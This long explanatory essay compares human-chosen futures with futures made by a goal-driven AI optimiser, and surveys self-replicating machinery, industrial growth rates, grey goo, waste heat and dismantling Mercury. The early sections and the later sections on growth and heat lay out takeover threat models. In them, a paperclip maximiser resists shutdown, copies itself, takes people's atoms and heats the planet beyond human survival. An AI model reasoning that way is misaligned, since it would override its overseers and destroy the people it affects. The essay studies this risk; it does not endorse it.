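# Self-replicating machinery, the use of cosmic resources, and whether human-made futures are better than optimiser-made ones

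## The question and the futures being compared

Philosophers who study the long-run future and researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare two uses of the matter and energy within reach of Earth. In a human-made future, humans, or successors they would endorse on reflection, choose what to build. In an optimiser-made future, a machine chooses, in pursuit of a goal that humans did not endorse. Both futures start with the same resources and end at heat death, when no usable energy remains. They differ in what they contain and who chose it. The question is whether the human-made future is better and, if so, whether that is because of what it contains or because humans chose it.

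The comparison matters more because whoever or whatever directs the first self-replicating system might decide how a large part of the universe is used. Such a system is a machine, or set of machines, that makes complete copies of itself from raw materials and energy. It could in principle take over a planet's resources, at a speed that depends on its replication rate, and then spread to other stars.

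### The paperclip maximiser

An optimiser is a system that picks the actions it expects will best achieve a single goal. Researchers usually write the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The optimiser scores each available action by multiplying each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to that outcome, then adding up the products. It takes the action with the highest score. This procedure works equally well whether the goal is noble or worthless.

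The standard example of a worthless future is one made by a paperclip maximiser, a machine whose utility function counts paperclips. *Squiggle maximizer (formerly paperclip maximizer)*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who mentioned it on the Extropians mailing list. The earliest known post dates from March 2003 and mentions paperclips only in passing. The best-known version is in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). He argued that a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could have "something completely arbitrary" as its sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If well-meaning programmers made a bad mistake in its goal system, it might turn the Earth,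 and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It is unclear who thought of the example first, because Bostrom presented his paper some months after Yudkowsky's post but must have written it earlier, and the two knew each other's work.

Many readers took the paperclip example to be about an AI whose makers told it to make paperclips and got what they asked for. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since said he meant a machine that is given some other goal, but whose internal processes converge on one that looks arbitrary to any human. The new name refers to the tiny paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles that such a machine might produce. An engineer would look for the fault in a different place in each case, but the difference matters little when comparing futures, because in both versions nobody wanted the universe that results.

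The paperclip example also works with a goal that seems less silly. An optimiser that counted smiles as a stand-in for human happiness might get the highest count by tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, which means turning all available matter into copies of that one pattern.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) illustrated the argument with a robot that takes whatever actions are most likely to win it games of chess. More computing power lets it examine more moves, and Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that money would buy it chess books and tutors. If someone switches it off, it plays no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that, and to make copies of itself and scatter them in case one is lost. The same reasoning applies to other goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*,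 lists space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work) as resources that help with almost every goal. A robot that values only chess gives no weight to the people who lose these resources. Similarly, Yudkowsky (2016) argues that a paperclip maximiser has a reason to take the atoms in human bodies even if it hates no one, because leaving them there means fewer paperclips.

An agent with a modest goal can still have reason to keep acquiring resources. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Its utility is 1 if 32 good paperclips exist and 0 if they do not, so its expected utility is the probability that it has succeeded. That probability never quite reaches 1, because the agent may have miscounted or overlooked a defect, and another inspection raises it slightly. If the inspection uses up nothing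 the agent values, and no other action would raise its expected utility more, the agent inspects again and gathers more resources to inspect with. An agent that cared only about its home planet would have similar reasons to harvest the rest of the cosmos, to build defences and computers for planning.

Impatience does not stop the process either. Suppose the agent discounts the future, so that anything at time *t* counts for δ^*t* of its present worth, with δ below 1. A probe launched at time *t* uses resources worth *c* and brings back resources worth *R* after a delay *L*. The launch's present value is δ^*t* × (δ^*L* × *R* − *c*). The factor δ^*t* shrinks the gain and the outlay in the same proportion, so a launch worth making today is also worth making in a hundred million years, if *R*, *c* and *L* stay the same. Bostrom makes this argument in words.

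He states some limits to his thesis himself. An agent that can't easily reach or use new resources may find the effort a waste, and one that arrives after its rivals have divided up the cosmos may find nothing left to take. He admits that "we do not currently fully comprehend" how superintelligences would reason if they were unsure whether they had rivals. The thesis also applies only to systems that have goals in the relevant sense. A sceptical blog post, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), interprets Omohundro as describing AIs of the kind that already existed. On that reading, Omohundro's claim is too strong, because an ordinary chess program ranks board positions, which contain no information about its power supply or money. His argument needs a system that models the wider world and chooses actions in it for the sake of its goal, as the paperclip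 maximiser does by stipulation.

### Why high intelligence need not bring good goals

Yudkowsky once thought, roughly, that a machine clever enough to take over the universe would also be clever enough to see that paperclips are not worth it. In an email exchange of December 1998, Bostrom remarked that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. He thought a superintelligence might recognise what is good and still lack the motive to act on it, so its builders should give it strong moral drives. Yudkowsky (1998) called this exactly the wrong answer and wanted builders to make an AI that would seek out correct answers, including moral ones. By 2016 he held the opposite view and was defending it against the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan (2016) thought AI catastrophe unlikely but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

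Bostrom's 2012 paper gives the mature version, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan his week flawlessly, scheduling all his pain for Tuesday. Similarly, Bostrom argues, even if there were objective moral truths that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might be a superb planner and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He allows some exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a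 mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

A paperclip maximiser would generally not change its goal, because it would judge the change by the goal it has now, and a future self that cared about poetry would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom's 2003 paper compares this with friendship, since someone who sets out to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend. An agent would rewrite its own goals in some special cases, for instance to make a promise or a threat that others can verify, but none of these cases tends to lead toward better goals.

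The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower form of it, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealised mathematical agents and as physical ones. If that is right, we can't infer that an agent is good from the fact that it is very intelligent. The argument doesn't establish how likely any particular goal is in the machines people actually build, so a reader can accept it and still think a literal paperclip maximiser very improbable.

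### Three senses of "human-made"

People who prefer a human-made future may mean that humans *built* what fills it, that what fills it *descended* from humans, or that humans *chose* what it would contain.

Having human builders is not enough to make a future good. If it were, a universe full of paperclips would be good, since human programmers wrote the paperclip maximiser for human purposes and every paperclip would trace back to their work.

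Descent looks more promising, since it covers our great-grandchildren. It also covers whole brain emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains. Bostrom notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an emulation might inherit the motives of the person it came from, and warns that copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. An emulation that had ended up caring only about paperclips would still have a human ancestor. Ordinary biological descendants could drift too, over enough generations. If descent is worth something, it seems to be because descendants tend to keep some of what their ancestors cared about, and then the caring does the work. (Some people do value the lineage for itself.)

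The remaining sense, that humans chose the future, is the one that gives "human-made future" a distinct meaning here. Humans can choose what a future contains without building it by hand. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people unsure how to judge an outcome could ask a superintelligence to estimate how they would have judged it after long and careful thought, with better memory and intelligence. A future that machines planned and built on those instructions would count as human-made, but one that humans picked in haste might not. In the same paper, Bostrom warned of a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people today might judge desirable but which has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. The definition therefore refers to what humans would endorse on reflection, so typing "make paperclips" into a machine does not amount to choosing a universe of paperclips.

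A remaining difficulty is which humans choose the future. Bostrom feared that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. Humans would have chosen that future, but most people would have had no say.

### Five outcomes

A paperclip universe is only one possible optimiser-made future. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) compares two stories. In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans stay on Earth or die out. The AIs have hopes, political squabbles, monuments to great robots of the past, and art that humans might not understand. In the other, a paperclip maximiser without consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, including human records, because they too are made of usable atoms. According to the essay, the default outcome is likely to fall somewhere between the two. People who argue with each other about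 "AI taking over" often have different stories in mind.

The comparison also includes two final outcomes, in which humanity might die out and leave nothing behind, or another species might use the resources that humans did not. Soares (2022), an AI safety researcher, asks whether humanity could leave the cosmos to aliens, and concludes that humanity should not destroy itself in that hope.

| Outcome | Who chooses the contents | What it contains | Sense in which it is human-made |
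|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made future | Humans, or successors they would endorse on reflection | Whatever they settle on, perhaps including many kinds of non-biological mind | Chosen |
| Rich AI civilisation | AIs that humans did not choose as successors | Many distinct, conscious AIs with art, science and politics of their own | Built, and perhaps descended |
| Paperclip universe | One optimiser | Paperclips and the machinery that makes them, with no conscious beings | Built |
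| Empty universe | Nobody | Stars, planets and gas, with no minds | None |
| Universe settled by aliens | Aliens | A conscious civilisation with a separate history | None |

These are pure cases, and a real future could fall between two rows. If humans came to endorse a rich AI civilisation on reflection and handed the future over to it, that civilisation would move to the top row even though its contents had not changed. The line between a rich AI civilisation and a paperclip universe can also be unclear. The computer scientist Venkat Arun suggests that relentless paperclip production might lead to exploration, conflict, evolution and perhaps culture as side effects, with rogue machines surviving inside the larger system much as some viruses may have begun as escaped pieces of cells. This is speculation, and a competent optimiser would have strong reason to eliminate rogues that use up its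 wire, but it does show that a barren goal need not produce a barren world. The paperclip universe in the table is barren by definition, which makes it the cleaner test.

### Which future is better, and which one humans have reason to prefer

*Should The Future Be Human?* quotes an account of Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party in which the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. Musk answered that yes, he was pro-human. The two men may have been answering different questions. One is which future is better impartially, giving nobody's interests extra weight for being human or for being ours. The other is which future humans have reason to prefer. Their attachments and rights may count here, just as a parent has reason to save her own child without believing that the child matters more than others do.

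The essay illustrates the gap with a hypothetical alien fleet. Scientists detect it heading for Earth and learn that the aliens plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans, and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. If humanity could defeat them by some clever trick, should it? Even Page would probably side with humanity, according to the essay, which defends that choice by appealing to basic rights to life, liberty and property. Those rights would justify it even if the aliens would go on to build something magnificent.

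But the example combines a killing with a replacement. Suppose instead that a natural plague wipes out humanity, and the aliens arrive on a vacant Earth a million years later. The aliens violate nobody's rights. Someone who still ranks this below a human-made future needs another reason. They might argue that the alien civilisation would contain less of value, or that human choice adds value of its own. Or they might grant that the alien future is equally good and say that humans may still want their own.

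## How replicating and mass-produced machinery uses up a planet

Using the resources within reach of Earth would take far more machinery than exists today, whoever directs the future. The quickest way to get it is to have machines make more machines. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a complete copy of itself. His account appeared posthumously in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed.

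### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann showed that a machine that carries instructions can build a machine at least as complicated as itself. Factories, by contrast, are usually more complicated than the things they make. A car plant, for example, has to contain everything that goes into making a car and much else.

His machine has three working parts. A constructor builds whatever a description specifies, taking components from a store around it. A copier duplicates any description it receives. A controller runs the other two in the right order. The machine also carries a description, which lists every component of the constructor, copier and controller and how they fit together, but does not list itself. Reproduction takes three steps:

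1. The controller feeds the description to the constructor, which follows it and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller feeds the same description to the copier, which duplicates it symbol by symbol without following it.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches the machine on.

The new machine has the same parts and the same description as its parent, so it can do the same again.

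The machine has to use the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy. Without the copy, its offspring would work but have no instructions, so the line would end there. Copying alone would produce only more descriptions. The description can't solve this by listing itself among the things to build, because it would then have to contain another description, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. Copying avoids this because a copier can duplicate a text without interpreting it.

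Living cells do something similar. Ribosomes follow genetic instructions to build proteins, while other enzymes copy the DNA without building anything from it. Like cells, von Neumann's machine also passes on changes. If the copier makes a mistake in the description of a part that isn't needed for reproduction, every later generation has the altered part. This would matter for space probes that copied themselves many times far from anyone who could repair them.

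### Mass production and replication

A factory that makes a million machines a year, none of which can make another, will have made ten million after ten years. If a single machine instead copies itself once a year, and each copy does the same, there will be only 1,024 after ten years. But the replicators overtake the factory's total during the 25th year, and after 40 years there are about a trillion of them against 40 million, so early counts are a poor guide to which process will matter more. Mass production gives *N* + *mt* machines after *t* years, where *N* is the starting number and *m* the yearly output. Replication gives *N* × 2^(*t*/*T*), where *T* is the doubling time in years.

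In practice, self-replicating and mass-produced machinery are hard to tell apart. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), an article from a Swiss business school, describes a plant near Mount Fuji where robots made by the Japanese company FANUC have assembled other FANUC robots around the clock since 2001. The plant needs chips, steel and electricity from elsewhere, so it is not a replicator by itself. But if we include its suppliers, their suppliers, and so on, we eventually reach a set of factories that together make everything they need except raw materials and energy. That set is a self-replicating system, even though no machine in it can copy itself.

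In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect robots to replicate in this way, with factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Today's world economy already comes close, since it makes nearly all its own equipment, but it can't make workers. Extra factories are of little use without people to staff them, so the number of people limits how fast the economy can grow.

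### How fast an automated industry could double

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) how fast industry could grow if machines could do all the work and industry reinvested everything it made. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and figures for how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out.

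An economy with only one product shows the method. Suppose that each $1 of yearly output uses up 50 cents of the product as an ingredient and 5 cents to replace worn-out equipment. That leaves 45 cents to invest. If it takes 75 cents of equipment to produce $1 a year, investing the 45 cents expands capacity at a rate of 45/75, or 0.6 a year. Output then doubles in ln 2 / 0.6, or about 1.2 years. (These numbers are invented.)

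Binder's calculation does this for 398 sectors at once. It puts the three quantities in tables, with *A* for ingredients, *D* for replacing worn-out equipment and *K* for the equipment needed. The growth rate *g* must satisfy (*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gKx*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *x* lists how much each sector produces. Only one growth rate allows every sector to produce a positive amount while all expand together. This is the fastest growth the economy can sustain with its existing methods. Economists name it after von Neumann, who also studied it.

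Binder first assumes that labour is free. He then adds the cost of replacing workers with robots and computers, which is small. A robot with a $30,000 body, working nearly all the time in place of people paid $30 an hour, would earn back that amount in about six weeks. Next, he doubles the costs of mining and energy, adds delays for transport and construction, and finally lets people consume part of the output. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years, calculated from his growth rates.

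| Assumptions, each row adding to the one above | Plants run as now | Full production in existing shifts | Emergency staffing | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Doubled mining and fossil-fuel costs | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
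| Some output consumed | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

"Emergency staffing" means that plants run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance. In the last column, they never stop. Binder thinks a robot economy would fall between the two. It would double in nine months to 1.2 years if all output were reinvested, and in 1.2 to 2.2 years if some were consumed.

The result doesn't depend much on his guesses about robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time at emergency staffing rises from 0.88 to 1.5 years, before the other adjustments. The result isn't specific to the United States either. A coarser calculation for 18 rich countries, with free labour, gives an average of about 1.3 years, leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable. Germany is slowest, at 1.8 years.

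In an economy growing this fast, construction would rise from under 5% of output to nearly 20%, and machinery from about 1% to 17%, while most consumer goods and services would vanish. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that today's economy would need several years to double its overall production, because it has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

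The row on consumption may matter most for comparing the two futures. People want homes, food and holidays, and resources spent on those can't be used to build factories. A paperclip maximiser wants paperclips, but it would end up with more of them if it built factories first. An optimiser-made future could therefore follow the faster rows of the table, while a human-made one would probably follow the slowest. If both started at the same size, with emergency staffing, the optimiser's industry would be about six times larger after seven years.

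### Ore, fuel and energy payback

A replicator that doubles every year soon needs a lot of ore. Iron is hardly a constraint. Its poorest usable ores are about half as rich as its best, so even at ten times today's extraction, each tonne of iron would need only about 1.4 times as much mining equipment. Copper is more of a constraint. Miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and now dig ore with about 0.5%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms mostly sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Binder finds that realistic declines in ore quality would slow growth only slightly, from a rate of 0.79 to about 0.77 a year.

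Fuel matters more. He estimates that building up to four times today's capital stock would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal is plentiful, but burning that much would wreck the climate. With emergency staffing, an economy that ran entirely on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the prices expected for 2030, would double in about 1.5 years instead of 0.88. With nuclear power, it would double in about 1.4 years. Neither figure includes building delays.

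These numbers depend on the energy payback time, which is how long a power source must run to produce the energy that went into building it. Solar panels at large plants today have a payback time of about a year. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow at a continuous rate above about 100% a year, even if nothing else uses energy, so it can't double in less than about eight months.

He argues that engineers could cut this a great deal, because most of the material in today's panels is there to make them last for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last comfortably longer than it takes to generate the energy used to make it. He sketches a thin plastic film that would last one year. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Allowing for the factories and their delays,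 the energy supply could double in about 16 days. The design exists only on paper and relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale. It also covers only energy, and robots and chips have much longer supply chains, which might slow everything else down.

### Faster replication with better technology

Forethought describes three stages as technology improves. In the first, people still do the physical work but AI directs them, perhaps through cameras and phones they wear. Better direction might make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would increase output roughly tenfold, but only once. The second stage is robot factories that need no people and can keep doubling. The third is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things almost atom by atom.

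Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot factories would at first double in about a year. One of their methods compares US manufacturing's output with its capital. In 2022 the sector added about half as much value as its equipment and buildings were worth, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. They expect AI control and night-time running to shorten that. This agrees well with Binder's figure, but the agreement counts for less because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting the approach.

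They then expect growth to speed up. Industries tend to cut their costs as they produce more, and on past experience the growth rate of robots might double after every one to five doublings in their number. If it doubles after every three, and the number of robots initially doubles in a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. The total would never exceed six years, however many doublings there were. That is physically impossible, so some physical limit must cap the growth rate.

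They base that top speed on animals. Because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, they suggest that machines could double in days or weeks. The comparison shows that something with a brain can reproduce that fast. But fruit flies eat sugar and protein that other organisms have already made, while an industry has to start from ore.

### Whether it would happen

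Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it on a forum objected that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. This is right about the tables, which don't show whether machines will ever do all the work. Binder more or less agrees. He says that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be correct.

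Binder's case that it would happen rests on other arguments, one of which is competition between countries. If two countries start level and their industries can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the output after two years. A country that banned the robots would fall behind even faster. Another argument concerns tasks that machines can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

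The argument about tasks is weaker than it sounds. Twenty-fold growth takes between four and five doublings, so an industry doubling yearly would stall within five years unless it had automated the remaining tasks by then. The argument also depends on the freed workers being able to do the remaining jobs. The competition argument seems stronger to me than any appeal to what economists usually see, but it is a claim about politics, and governments have sometimes agreed to limit technologies that would have helped them. Neither doubt applies much to an optimiser that already controls capable robots. It would have no voters or investors to persuade, and building more machinery would serve almost any goal it had.

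### Grey goo

The most famous replicators are much smaller than factories. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first attempt to quantify ecophagy, the eating of the environment by self-replicating machines. Living things contain both carbon to build with and chemical energy to run on, which makes them a much better target than rock, whose natural radioactivity supplies roughly a trillionth of the power the machines would need. The world's living matter weighs about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, roughly a billionth of the Earth's mass, so a swarm of these machines, often called grey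 goo, would destroy the biosphere but leave nearly all the planet untouched.

Freitas assumes a machine of about 70 million atoms that reproduces in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them, one such machine and its copies would convert all living matter in a little over two hours. Travel would slow them, since machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take about a month to get around the world. Releasing them at a million sites at once would cut the travel time to about 40 minutes.

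Heat is harder to avoid. He estimates that rearranging chemical bonds in this way would release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram. The rest is simple arithmetic:

- Converting 5 × 10^15 kilograms at 100 megajoules each releases about 5 × 10^23 joules.
- An Earth that is 4°C warmer gives off about 10^16 watts more than it does now.
- Getting rid of the heat at that rate takes about 5 × 10^7 seconds, or roughly 20 months.

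The replicators could go faster, but they would get hotter. If they raised the average temperature of the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about 12 days, but the heat would cook the living matter they feed on, and they would be very easy to notice. Replicators slow enough to hide would still have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of living matter each year to outpace plant regrowth. Freitas concludes that careful monitoring would detect every version he considers early enough to respond.

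The 20-month figure is best treated as a rough estimate. It covers only the last doubling, and he says elsewhere that the whole heat-limited period lasts about twice as long, which would be a little over three years. But he also mentions that far more efficient chemistry might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. The last doubling could then take about 17 minutes without boiling the oceans, though nobody knows how to design such a machine. People would notice a 4°C rise long before it was complete, but detection would help only if they could act on it, and they might have no weapon against the cause.

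### What stops natural replicators

Some bacteria can double in number every 15 to 20 minutes. If a single bacterium and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in about two days. Whatever prevents this might also stop a self-replicating machine.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists what a population needs for steady exponential growth. It needs plenty of materials, energy and information, a way to get rid of waste, and room to spread out, and its members must not die or get eaten too fast. Bacteria usually run out of one of these within hours. In much of the open ocean, for example, plankton run short of iron. Grey goo of the usual designs might run short of sulphur, which could make it reproduce up to 41 times more slowly.

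Crowding alone can end exponential growth. If six-sided machines on a flat plain each place copies against their own sides, then after about five generations neighbours surround the machines in the middle, and only those at the edge can still reproduce. The edge grows much more slowly than the area inside it, so the population now grows with the square of time. Running out of food also ends exponential growth. Ecologists often describe this with the equation *dN*/*dt* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*), where *r* is the growth rate without limits and *K* is the largest population the environment can support. Growth is nearly exponential while *N* is small, and stops as *N* approaches *K*.

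An artificial replicator might escape predators more easily than other limits on its growth, because nothing has evolved to eat it. In December 2024, a group of scientists similarly warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms with mirror-image molecules, might have few natural predators and get past many immune defences.

Drexler later changed his mind about how much grey goo mattered. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology does not need free-living replicators. The machines could instead be fixed in place inside a desktop factory, unable to feed on anything in nature. Drexler and Phoenix thought an accident was unlikely, because a replicator that could survive outside would be difficult to build and bring little benefit. They worried more about deliberate weapons, and still thought nobody should be allowed to build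 such replicators. Their argument is more reassuring about laboratory accidents than about an optimiser, which might have a use for machines that eat the biosphere.

### Waste heat

Heat also limits ordinary factories. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat to space only by radiating it. A summary of 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with a researcher on advanced AI, describes this as the hardest physical limit on Earth to engineer around.

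*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives a simple way to calculate the warming. A surface radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so if machines add heat equal to a fraction *f* of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the temperature rises from *T* to *T* × (1 + *f*)^(1/4).

The world now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) put data centres' electricity use in 2024 at about 415 terawatt-hours, an average of about 47 gigawatts, or about a quarter of one per cent of world energy use. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, a figure that Naudé (2026) also uses in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*. One per cent of that is 1.2 × 10^15 watts, or 60 times present energy use. If energy use doubles every year, it reaches that level in log₂ 60 years, or just under six. The added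 heat would raise the Earth's average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C) by 288 × (1.01^(1/4) − 1), or about 0.7°C.

That leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe, the formula gave 0.36°C and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C, so the true figure for the example is probably somewhat higher.

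If doubling continued after the 0.7°C rise, waste heat would reach 10% of absorbed sunlight a little over three years later, with about 7°C of warming. About 12.6 years from the start, it would equal absorbed sunlight, and the average temperature would be near 70°C. Slower growth would delay each stage in proportion to the doubling time. Waste heat would take about 13 years to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight with a doubling time of 2.2 years, and about 180 years at the 2.3% annual growth that Naudé takes as the historical rate. Cutting waste heat to a tenth through better efficiency would delay every stage by only 3.3 doublings.

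Captured sunlight adds less heat than fuel does. Burning coal or splitting uranium releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground, so all of it is extra. A solar panel uses light that was arriving anyway, and most of that light would have warmed the ground. The panel adds heat only because it reflects less light than the surface it covers. Suppose the surface reflects 30% and the panel 10%. The extra heat is then (0.3 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 22%, of the energy the panel absorbs. Real panels turn only part of that energy into electricity, so the extra heat is a larger share of the useful power. Power beamed down from solar satellites would count as extra heat, as fuel does.

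An economy that runs on the sunlight falling on the Earth can't use more energy than that sunlight supplies. Fewer than 13 doublings of present energy use would match all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and long before that, solar panels would have to cover farmland, forests and oceans.

The amount of heat a planet can tolerate depends on who is in charge. People need crops, liquid water and air cool enough to live in, so a human-made future would have to stop growing, or move its industry off the planet, within a few doublings of the 1% mark. An optimiser only has to keep its machines working. If they could run at an average planetary temperature of 127°C, at which nobody could live, then by the same formula energy use could double about 14 times from its present level, compared with about six times to reach the 1% mark. At one doubling a year, growth could continue for about eight years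 past that mark.

Even then, the machinery would have used up the surface and hardly touched the rest. Lifting all of the Earth's matter into space would take about 2 × 10^32 joules. All the sunlight that the planet absorbs would take around 60 million years to supply that much energy. This is one reason why proposals to take a planet apart usually start with Mercury, which is much smaller and closer to the Sun.

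## How replicating machines could spread beyond Earth

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could use solar energy to take Mercury apart, turn the material into more solar collectors, and use their power to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that the absence of aliens is more puzzling than it looks, since aliens in millions of other galaxies could have done the same. The plan needs technology that nobody has. They assume that humans will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does, including reproduction and thought, and that any task can be automated.

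### Taking Mercury apart

Their target is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors that orbit the Sun and together catch most of its 3.8 × 10^26 watts of output. The collectors would mostly be large mirrors. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, about the same as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

The work runs in a loop. Collectors supply power, the power lifts rock off the planet, and factories turn the rock into more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

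- The seed is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches the planet as useful energy.
- A tenth of that energy lifts material into space. The rest goes on refining it or is lost.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
- Five years pass between lifting material and having it at work in orbit.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance supplies about 9,000 watts per square metre. The seed therefore collects 9 gigawatts, delivers 3 and uses 0.3 for lifting. Lifting a kilogram takes about 9 megajoules, so the seed lifts 33 kilograms a second. At that rate, it lifts enough rock for another square kilometre of collectors in less than three days, and enough for about 670 square kilometres in five years. Processing takes up nearly all of the cycle.

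In their calculation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four. Shortening the processing time *τ*, with the seed and efficiencies unchanged, would greatly reduce the total time. The collecting area *P* grows according to *dP*/*dt* = *kP*(*t* − *τ*), where *k* is about 135 a year. It soon settles into exponential growth at the rate *λ* that satisfies *λe*^(*λτ*) = *k*.

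| Processing time | Doubling time of the swarm | Time to lift all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 36 years |
| 2 years | 4 months | 17 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 6 years |
| 3 months | 3.5 weeks | 3.6 years |

This simplified version gives 36 years where Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation gives 31, so the table's other rows may also be slightly too long. Armstrong (2018), in *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, said that anyone who really did this would finish in 15 years or less, which would fit a processing time of about 20 months. He also said that the details hardly matter once the loop is complete. The equation supports him, since the total would rise from 36 years to 59 if a hundredth of the energy were used for lifting instead of a tenth.

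### Heat and energy delivery

Armstrong and Sandberg account for the energy but not the waste heat. By the end of the disassembly, much of the Sun's output would be going to Mercury, which has about a seventh of the Earth's surface area. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, calculates that if Mercury received all of the Sun's power as heat, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The planet's rock and iron melt at around 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000, so the launchers would melt. The receivers for the beamed power might fail sooner, because they would probably get hottest and would also have to convert energy efficiently.

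The machines would therefore have to work more slowly. Pulling all of Mercury's matter free of its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. On the post's assumption that every joule of lifting leaves one joule of heat on the planet, the job would take about 50 years with the surface at 4,000 kelvin, 850 years at 2,000 kelvin and nearly 14,000 years at 1,000 kelvin. If nine-tenths of the energy used became heat on the surface, which is consistent with Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, the job would take nine times as long at each temperature.

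Lighter mirrors would help most. If they weighed a hundredth as much, the swarm would need only 1% of Mercury and about 1.7% of the energy, and the 850 years would shrink to about 14. Asteroids are another option, since they are spread out and lose heat more easily. The main asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, but that might nearly be enough for mirrors this light. Armstrong thinks builders would probably use large asteroids.

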